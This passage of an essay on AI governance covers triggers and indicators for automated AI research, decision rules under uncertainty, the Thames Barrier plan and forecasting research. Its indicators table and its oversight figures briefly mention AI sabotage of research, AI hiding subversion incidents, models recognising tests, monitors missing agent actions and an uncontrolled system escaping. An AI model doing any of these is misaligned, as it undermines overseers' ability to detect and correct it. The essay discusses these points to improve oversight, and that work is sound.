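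Early groundwork may also bind later people to today's mistakes. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill warned against locking in present best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. A definition of wisdom could lock in errors in the same way. Suppose developers train a system always to do what a wiser version of its present self would want, and define "wiser" using the theory of probability they currently favour. The system would have to keep using that theory even if it later found it inadequate.

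This is a reason to settle very little and to keep those decisions easy to change. Before relying on a system's judgement, a company or government could write down what would count as evidence of poor judgement, who could then end the reliance, and when the rule allowing it would lapse. It could also bar the system from taking irreversible actions until people had reviewed the reasons for them. None of this requires a theory of ethics, which can probably wait.

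## How would anyone know that a decision point had arrived?

Deadlines for preparation only help if people notice that a decision is getting close. Gradual change makes that hard (the "boiling the frog" problem). If the pace of AI research rose by 5% a month, it would double in about 14 months, but nobody would feel much difference from one month to the next. People would get used to each new level and judge the next advance against it.

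In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a clear point that marks the start of the explosion, such as when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. If people chose the threshold later, anyone who stood to lose from a slowdown would have a reason to argue for a higher one.

### What makes a trigger usable

A *trigger* is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a stated action or review. Whether a trigger such as "50% of the labour" has been met depends on what counts as automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", AI does most of a task from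 a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger had therefore been met if AL3 counts as automation, but was only about halfway to being met if the standard is AL4. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to any measure of this kind because AI also changes what work a company does. If AI takes over half of the researchers' old tasks and they fill the time with new ones, the automated share depends on whether the company uses the old list of tasks or the new one.

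A trigger also has to be hard to game. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, so a company nearing a limit could lower its score by having staff write more detailed instructions. A company that wanted to impress investors could do the reverse. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic compiles its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Manipulation would be harder if an outside rater scored a random sample of the same records. The rules could also treat a missing report as if the trigger had fired.

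Even an honest measure is useless if it comes too late. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 50% around February 2027. If it kept doubling at the same rate, it would get there by early October 2026, before a quarterly report came out. Two readings cannot show which is right. Either way, the trigger has to leave time for both measurement and response:

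latest trigger date = decision date − reporting delay − lead time

If figures take three months to appear and an emergency law takes one month to pass, the trigger must be set at the level expected four months before the law is needed. If the share of work led by AI doubled every five or six weeks, a law meant to be in force when that share reached 50% would need a trigger at about 6%.

Finally, the trigger has to lead to some action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which their automation figures would lead to limits. A usable rule might be that if an outside rater finds that AI led half of a company's research in two successive months, the board must meet within ten days, and no model may train its successor until the board has voted. Requiring two months rather than one would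 reduce false alarms but add a month's delay. Companies might not keep such a promise under pressure. Governments could use a similar trigger to call an international convention.

### Fourteen indicators

The share of work that AI does is only one possible measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some track automation or the pace of progress, and others track the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

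| Indicator | What it measures | Main weakness | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | What AI could do alone | Real research is messier; models soon reach the top score | Yes, for released models |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Costly; depends on participants' skill | Yes, with funding |
| Staged sabotage | How much of it the company's monitoring catches | Does not show whether AI would try it unprompted | No |
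| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Models may recognise a test | Partly |
| Computing efficiency | Fall in computing needed for a given score | Does not show what caused the gain | Roughly |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | Subjective | No |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Reliance on AI when, for example, launching a training run | Staff may understate it | No |
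| Researchers' time | Shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Misses mental effort and work away from the screen | No |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Errors found during and after review | Companies may define defects differently | No |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | AI may hide them | Only if companies disclose them |
| Headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the work, and how unequal their output is | Hiring also follows funding and strategy | Partly |
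| Use of computing power | Shift towards running AI inside the company | Customer demand also changes the mix | Rough estimates |
| Computing's share of research spending | Replacement of staff by machines | Also rises with chip prices and larger training runs | No |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules | No |

Most of these indicators record automation only after it has happened. Tests of research ability can give earlier warning, but nobody knows exactly how a test score translates into automation at a company.

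Some indicators may also give little warning until very late. Headcount, for example, could rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while AI still can't do a few essential tasks. A company might automate everything except choosing the direction of research and see little acceleration. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators.

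Combining indicators helps with some of this. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI is reliable, and a rise in defects might be tolerable if people make the important decisions, but both together would be much more worrying.

Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval look particularly useful for spotting decision points. When a company decides to let AI start large training runs without approval, the change appears on the list before the runs take place. The list would need checking against actual practice, since managers might grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

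### How the indicators disagreed in 2026

Accurate indicators can still conflict. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes automation at the level of a model, a researcher, a laboratory and the whole economy. A model can improve without making researchers much faster, and even if they do work faster, the laboratory may not speed up if they still have to wait for experiments.

METR tests models directly to estimate their *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, those tests could not have shown whether the model had passed it.

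Evidence about whether AI could do researchers' work was no firmer. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its models had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could replace researchers completely.

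Even a reliable figure for individual productivity would have to be converted into a pace of progress, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's conversion. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. A fourfold gain could therefore be far from doubling progress or close to it, depending on which estimate is right.

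Measures of the laboratory's overall pace avoid this conversion. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold based on fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate did not establish a doubling. Six weeks later, METR estimated a rate 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

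METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be well below 2. The baseline matters too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Doubling that newer pace would make progress nearly four times as fast as in the two years before April 2024. But the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so it may have had little to do with AI automating research. A threshold for automation has to specify both the baseline and how much of the change AI must have caused.

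It should also specify how to fit the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two calculations that Anthropic made on the same index. If the break in the trend is placed at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. If it is placed at the later Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.28-fold increase. Anyone free to choose the break after seeing the data could therefore choose whether growth had doubled and set off a trigger based on doubling.

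Oversight figures are just as easy to misread. According to Mint, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than one billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. Staging sabotage attempts to see whether the monitor catches them would help to tell which.

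### What only the companies can see

Even specialists were late to recognise that progress had accelerated. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's November estimate depended on models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had stayed steady apart from a single jump at Mythos.

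Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores and interviews with researchers, but redacted much of the published report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders could therefore read the warning but not most of the evidence they would need to judge how much further the acceleration might go.

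Companies also hold records of how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which researchers need to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Only the companies know where AI takes part in their high-stakes decisions, how they decide to expand its internal use, and how many incidents they have kept private. In their September paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on all of this. The reports would help governments and auditors judge how likely an explosion is, whether one has begun and whether people still have control. Existing reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has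 resident inspectors.

Standard reports would need shared definitions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common list of research tasks, modelled on the US government's database of occupations, so that "AI helps with experiment design" would mean the same thing at each company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals would be a poor trigger because they could hide a company that was far ahead of the rest. If AI led 70% of the research at one company and 20% at each of four others of equal size, the industry figure would be only 30%.

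Even with better reporting, observers would still need a definition of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that stating precisely what would count as one is "tricky and remains an area for future work".

### When to act on an alarm

Since no indicator is perfect, decision-makers need to know how sure they should be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let *L* be the loss that timely action avoids, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when:

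*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an explosion is beginning, and that an indicator detects 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would be real and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms in the other 950. So only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

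Whether 30% is enough depends on the response. The costs and losses here are invented:

| Response | *C* | *L* | Act if *p* is above | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the board and bring in outside evaluators | 1 | 10 | 9% | Act |
| Pause the largest training run for a month | 20 | 100 | 17% | Act |
| Put the company under state control | 80 | 100 | 44% | Wait |

Although the same alarm is more likely false than true, it justifies a pause, but not a takeover. A second alarm from an equally good and independent indicator would raise the probability to about 77%, enough for all three responses. But two indicators drawn from one company's records may share errors, in which case the second adds much less.

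With these numbers, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 2.4 times *C*. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1.2%, and acting is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 86 times *C*. Between those ratios, people should take the precaution only if there is an alarm. Above both, they should take it without waiting for an alarm, and below both, they should ignore the alarm.

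The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the first alarm, an estimate of 1% would rise to only 7%, while an estimate of 20% would rise to 67%. Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. With a 10% false-alarm rate and independent monthly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no explosion is about 72%. If each one led to an expensive pause, people would soon stop responding to the alarms.

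Nobody knows the detection rate, because there has never been an intelligence explosion to detect. Past data can give some idea of the false-alarm rate. For example, a trigger set at a 50% rise in the pace of Epoch's index would have fired during the acceleration of 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research.

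## How can one choose well when the probabilities are disputed?

To judge whether an alarm justifies action, people need a starting estimate of how likely the danger is, but they may not agree on one. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, on how things work, or on how to value outcomes. Decisions about advanced AI can involve all three disagreements at once.

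Decision theory offers several rules for such cases. Following *expected value* means multiplying each of an option's payoffs by its probability, adding up the results and picking the option with the highest total. *Maximin* and *minimax regret* need no probabilities. Maximin means picking the option whose worst payoff is least bad. Minimax regret means picking the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option pays in a given situation and what the best option would have paid there.

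Suppose a frontier developer has a model that could take over much of its research. The company can continue at full speed, slow down for six months or stop. The payoffs here are invented:

| Option | Safeguards work | Safeguards fail | Rival about to overtake | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −400 | 60 | −400 | 400 |
| Slow for six months | 80 | −50 | 20 | −50 | 50 |
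| Stop | 30 | 0 | −40 | −40 | 100 |

Stopping is the maximin choice, because its worst payoff, −40, is the least bad. Slowing is the minimax regret choice. Compared with the best choice in each case, a company that slows loses 20 if the safeguards work, 50 if they fail and 40 if a rival is about to overtake, so its largest regret is 50. The largest regret is 100 for stopping and 400 for continuing.

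For expected value, leave the rival out at first and let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail:

continue: 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 100 − 500*p*

slow: 80(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 80 − 130*p*

stop: 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 30*p*

Continuing is better than slowing only if 370*p* is less than 20, that is, if the chance of failure is below about 5.4%. Slowing is best between about 5.4% and 50%, and stopping is best above 50%. So at a 3% chance of failure, the three rules give three different answers.

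People can disagree about a probability and still agree on what to do. Leaving the rival aside, slowing down has the higher expected value when the chance of failure is above 5.4%. Board members who put that chance at 10%, 25% and 40% should therefore all vote to slow down, and they can stop arguing about the number. If one member says 2% and another says 20%, their disagreement affects the decision and is worth some of the board's scarce time. A 30% chance that a rival is about to overtake raises the threshold only to about 7%.

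The payoffs are a bigger problem, because somebody has to make them up. If the loss from a failure at full speed is 4,000 points instead of 400, the dividing line falls to about 0.5%. If the loss from stopping while a rival overtakes is 60 points instead of 40, the maximin choice changes from stopping to slowing, and nobody could use evidence to defend one of those figures over the other.

An odder weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody following the rule would choose can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, putting the whole company to work on containing its own model, which would pay 60 if the safeguards fail and −100 in the other two situations. Its largest regret is 200, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best possible payoff when safeguards fail to 60, so the largest regret from slowing rises to 110, while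 the largest regret from stopping stays at 100. The rule now picks stopping instead of slowing. Anyone who controls the list of options can exploit this by adding an option that changes the result.

### Testing one plan against many futures

If the numbers are this shaky, it makes more sense to vary them than to pick one set. *Robust decision making* is a method based on this idea. Lempert and Popper trace it to work at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy, particularly on future wars. The three set out the approach in their 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than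 what the long-term future will bring.

Analysts start with a plan, test it against many possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in almost every future, even if another would do better in the one they think most likely.

In this example, the plan to slow down for six months counts as a success if the company repairs its safeguards before it resumes and before a rival catches up. Nobody knows how long the repair will take or how soon the rival will catch up, so the example uses four values for each, which gives 16 futures, again invented. For each future, the table shows the simplest version of the plan that succeeds.

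| Time the repair takes | Rival catches up in 2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Extra staff | Flexible | Fixed | Fixed |
| 6 months | None | Extra staff | Fixed | Fixed |
| 9 months | None | Extra staff | Flexible | Flexible |
| 12 months | None | None | Extra staff | Flexible |

The fixed six-month plan succeeds in only four futures. In the others, either six months is too short for the repair or the rival catches up first. The fixed date causes some of these failures, so the first revision is to resume as soon as the repair passes an outside test. This flexible plan succeeds in eight futures and fails in the rest because the rival catches up before the repair is finished. The second revision is therefore to hire and train extra safety staff beforehand. If they halve the repair time, the plan succeeds in 12 futures.

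In three of the four remaining failures, the rival is only two months behind, as the Chinese rival is in *AI 2027*. This is more useful to know than the score, because it shows that no schedule the company sets for itself would help in those cases. The company would need something else, such as an agreement with the rival that both sides had prepared earlier.

The proportion of successes, 12 out of 16, depends on which futures the analyst included, so it isn't a 75% chance of success. Adding a column for a rival one month behind would lower it, and a danger that nobody thought to include can't show up as a failure. Real studies use computers to run far more futures and search for patterns among the failures, but they have the same limits. In Lempert (2015), the computer's role is to help people discuss a decision, "not to dictate conclusions".

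Robustness also costs money, because the extra staff draw salaries even if the safeguards turn out to work. A competitor who had bet on the safeguards working would have saved that money.

In AI policy, the method is still mostly a recommendation. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that plans built on a contested forecast tend to lead to overconfidence, or to gridlock because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments should not base policy on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030. Neither work shows that an AI company or a ministry has made better decisions by using the method.

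### Planning the switches

Robust decision making shows where a plan fails. A related method, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), deals with what to do next and when. A plan made this way has a long-term vision, a few actions to take now and a framework for choosing later ones.

Planners first identify the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objectives, which Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) call an adaptation tipping point in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*. A flood wall, for example, reaches its tipping point at a certain sea level, no matter what year that occurs. Planners then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with the tipping points as stations where they have to change lines. Finally, they choose signposts, the measurements that show a tipping point is near, and set each trigger early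 enough to put the next action in place before the current one fails.

The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government's Environment Agency launched in 2012 to protect London from flooding. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers. The largest is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes against storm tides. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff update the plan every ten years. Every five years, they check indicators such as population, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea-level rise.

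One tipping point is the number of closures beyond which the Thames Barrier's gates don't have enough time out of use for repairs. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, gives a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The barrier has to close more often as the sea rises. The prepared response is to raise the walls upstream, which lets higher tides pass safely and reduces the number of closures. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the wall heights are fixed in advance and only the dates for raising the walls can change.

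The agency has seven options for what should follow the present barrier, including upgrading it, storing flood water in marshes and building a new one further downstream. It plans to secure land for all of them until it chooses. Whichever it picks, it expects London to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks by 2120.

At the first full review, in 2023, simulations of future closures led the Environment Agency to bring forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The agency also moved the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It had favoured two of the options in 2012, but by 2023 the options' costs and benefits had become much more similar, so it kept them all open. Committing to one early would have removed that flexibility for little gain.

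The date for replacing the barrier stayed at 2070. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so sea level gave no reason to change it. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials now thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because frequent use was wearing it out. A replacement could take 30 years to build.

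Given the lead time, construction may have to start by 2030 if the new barrier must work by 2060. That is ten years before the official 2040 deadline for even choosing an option. If the barrier must work by 2050, construction should have started in 2020. The same report expects closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the raised walls are due to relieve the barrier.

The flood walls may also be late. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, and Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that people inside the agency doubt it can get enough landowners to cooperate. Officials estimate that a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

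The plan made it easier to change course, and the agency did, but it may still act too late. Nobody can say whether a plan based on a single forecast would have done worse, because London couldn't try both. An accurate signpost can still miss the problem. Sea levels matched the forecast, but the gates wore out faster than expected. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tracked its models' test scores but didn't notice its staff losing the ability to check the models' work.

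### From decades to days

A review every ten years is too slow for a decision due on Friday, but London's defences also depend on a decision made within hours. The Tyndall Centre's *Will London soon be underwater?* describes how forecasters work around the clock and staff close the barrier when they expect the water to rise over the walls upstream. Staff don't have to debate how much London is worth protecting or design a gate that night, because other people did that work years earlier and left them a rule for closing the barrier, a forecasting system and a barrier that works.

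The same division of labour could work for AI. The company in the 16-future example could run the analysis and hire the staff months ahead. When the safeguards failed, its leaders would only have to estimate two numbers and look up the matching entry in the table. The table would not help them if it left out the real situation, and unlike people who plan for storms, they could not improve the rule for the next season. Mengesha points out that coordination in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades of practice, and thinks short response times and severe harms make learning this way infeasible or undesirable for AI.

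Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios instead. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. The authority running the registry could spot plans that conflict, or an emergency that everyone expects someone else to handle. People can share how they would respond to a disaster even if they disagree about how likely it is.

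Opponents are a harder problem than speed because they can react to a plan. The Thames plan doesn't affect how the sea behaves, but a rival company may read a pause policy and change its behaviour. In the first example, suppose the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing and there is a 10% chance that a rival is about to overtake. Continuing is then worth 46 on average and slowing is worth 61. But if slowing down encourages the rival to speed up, and this raises the second probability to 40%, slowing is worth only 43, which is less than the 46 from continuing. A payoff table misleads if people fix the probabilities before choosing and the choice itself changes them. A visible slowdown could also have the opposite effect and lead the rival to slow down too.

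Others can also manipulate a published trigger. If a company announces that it will end any pause once a rival is within two months of catching up, a rival that wants the pause to continue has a reason to hide its progress, and an investor who wants the pause to end has a reason to exaggerate that progress.

Applied to an opponent, maximin assumes that the other side will do whatever hurts most. That is sound in a game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But rival AI companies both lose if an uncontrolled system escapes, so a company that always assumes the most hostile response could start the race it fears. It would do better to give its draft plan to a team playing the rival, let the team respond in the rival's interest, and add each damaging response to the list of futures.

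Even well-meaning rivals may fail to cooperate if they don't know where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate, because each expected the others to contribute less. Adaptive pathways need tipping points, which engineers can calculate for the Thames, but nobody knows how much automated AI research is too much. A company or a group of rivals can still pick a line and agree to act on it, but the line will be a convention instead of a measurement, so it will be easier to dispute.

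### When people disagree about values

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Two directors who both put the chance of failure at 3% can vote differently if one scores a failure as −400 and the other as −4,000. They may think they disagree about probability when they disagree about how much weight to give the lives of future people compared with patients who would go without new treatments during a delay.

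Robust decision making can at least make disagreements about values explicit. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes how modelling can make trade-offs between actions more transparent when stakeholders want different things. Analysts can score each plan separately on lives, money and freedom, without merging the scores into one number. If a plan scores worse than another on every measure, people can reject it even if they disagree about which measure matters most, but they still have to choose among the remaining plans.

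*Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which moral view is right, and philosophers have proposed ways to act under it. Suppose a company is 70% confident that its models have no interests that matter morally and 30% confident that they do. It could protect the models, for example by sparing them tasks that seem to distress them. If the models have no such interests, protecting them wastes 5 units of value. If they do, leaving them unprotected does 100 units of harm.

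The simplest approach is to act on the view one finds most likely, so the company would do nothing. It would do nothing even if it were only 51% confident that its models lack interests, however much harm it risked. Another approach is to treat moral views like uncertain facts and average the losses under each view, weighted by probability. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from protecting the models and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from doing nothing, so the company should protect them. This holds as long as the chance that the models have interests is above about 5%, and people with very different opinions might all accept that it is.

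But the average assumes that both views measure harm in the same units. One view counts wasted money and the other counts suffering in a new kind of being, and neither provides a way to convert between them. If the suffering counts as 10 units instead of 100, the average loss is 3 from doing nothing and still 3.5 from protection, so the company should do nothing. Averaging can also let a view that almost nobody believes determine the decision if the stakes would be enormous under that view.

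A third approach avoids the exchange rate by imagining a parliament in which each moral view holds seats in proportion to its credibility. The 30% bloc could offer its votes on other matters in return for protections that require little sacrifice from the 70% bloc. The result depends on the voting rules, since under simple majority rule the 70% bloc never needs to bargain.

These approaches are most useful for finding compromises between moral views. For example, a company might store the weights of retired models instead of deleting them, which costs little if the models don't matter morally and leaves room to make amends if they do. People can also agree early on which actions need broad consent because some serious moral view regards them as catastrophic. But a company can't use these approaches to establish in advance which values are correct, or even which approach to use, because choosing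 between them is partly a moral question.

They can also settle who decides. If a company calculates the average using only its directors' moral opinions, no one else affected by the decision has a say in the weights. A legislature could decide beforehand who sets those weights and how others can challenge them.

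## Can good judgement be developed before the situation exists?

Even with a well-prepared decision rule, people still have to judge whether it was meant for the case in front of them. Staff at the Thames Barrier need knowledge to understand the tide tables, and they can follow a procedure for closing the gates when the forecast passes an agreed height. They need judgement when a gauge gives an implausible reading and they have to decide whether the sea is behaving unusually or the gauge is faulty.

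People usually develop judgement by handling many similar cases. Nobody has handled an intelligence explosion, so people can only prepare for one by practising on something else.

### When to trust intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to argue about expert intuition and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and used it if it seemed to work. Other researchers had found that nurses caring for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army early in his career and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that the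 assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty didn't fade.

Two conditions separate the nurses from the young Kahneman. The situation has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has learned them, because a wrong intuition feels just like a right one.

An intelligence explosion meets neither condition. Nobody knows which signs come before a bad outcome, and signs that people learn from one generation of models may not hold for the next. Feedback could even be harmful. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

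An AI company could learn a false lesson from good luck. Suppose each release of a new model carries a 10% chance of serious failure. The chance that five releases in a row go well is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Most executives who took that risk five times would have a clean record and more faith in their instincts.

Statistical formulas often beat experts when the cues are weak, because a formula applies the same cues in the same way every time. But building one takes a large set of similar past cases, so formulas can't replace intuition here.

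Kahneman and Klein call expertise *fractionated*, meaning that someone can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. An auditor, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Deciding whether to let AI run AI research also involves several kinds of judgement, and people can practise the more familiar ones now. An engineer can look for sabotage that colleagues have planted in some code and find out the same afternoon what she missed. A manager can predict how long a safety repair will take and then check. But nobody can practise judging whether a rival government would keep its word during an intelligence explosion.

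The most valuable part of judgement to develop may be noticing that a case is unfamiliar. Klein regards this as a sign of expertise, as when a doctor sees that a patient's symptoms fit no known pattern and deliberately searches for the cause. Trainers could teach this skill by mixing in cases that break the rule people have just learned.

Klein's *premortem* helps people voice doubts they might keep to themselves once their organisation has committed to a plan. Team members imagine that the plan has already failed disastrously, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Experiments suggest that people think of more criticisms when they treat the outcome as certain, but this doesn't show that teams who hold premortems make better decisions.

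### How much forecasting training helps

The evidence on forecasting is much better than the evidence on most parts of judgement, because researchers can score forecasts. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five university groups forecast world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how their group, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts two years in a row. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could update their answers until the question closed.

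The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to get training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put the first year's 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

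The table gives the average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. A Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
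|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Someone who always put 56% on the outcome that happened would score 0.39. Training alone raises that probability to 58%, training and teamwork together raise it to 63%, and the superforecasters reach 69%. The superforecasters' lead comes partly from selection, so a company couldn't expect the same result from putting its existing managers in a team.

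*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of the training experiment. Training never took more than an hour, and it improved scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and 6% to 7% in the next two. Comparing an event with similar past events was the habit most clearly linked to accuracy. The lessons on political reasoning, about power players and institutions, had no such link.

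Experience alone did little to improve forecasts. In the second year, untrained veterans of the tournament scored 0.39 on average, the same as untrained newcomers. People who updated each forecast more often did better, but they may have been more motivated or had more recent news. Decades in government or in AI may therefore do little for someone's forecasts unless they also check them against what happened.

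*Forecasting Tournaments* also attributes part of the project's advantage over a simple average of the crowd to *aggregation*, which means combining many people's forecasts into one. Even a simple average helps. If three people put 50%, 70% and 90% on an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02, with a mean of about 0.23. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Averaging works because some errors cancel out, so it helps much less if all three people rely on the same misleading report.

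All of these results come from volunteers, most of whom had some postgraduate education. They could take their time and had no stake in the answers. The experiments tested whether forecasts improved, and nobody had to act on the forecasts.

### How far ahead accuracy reaches

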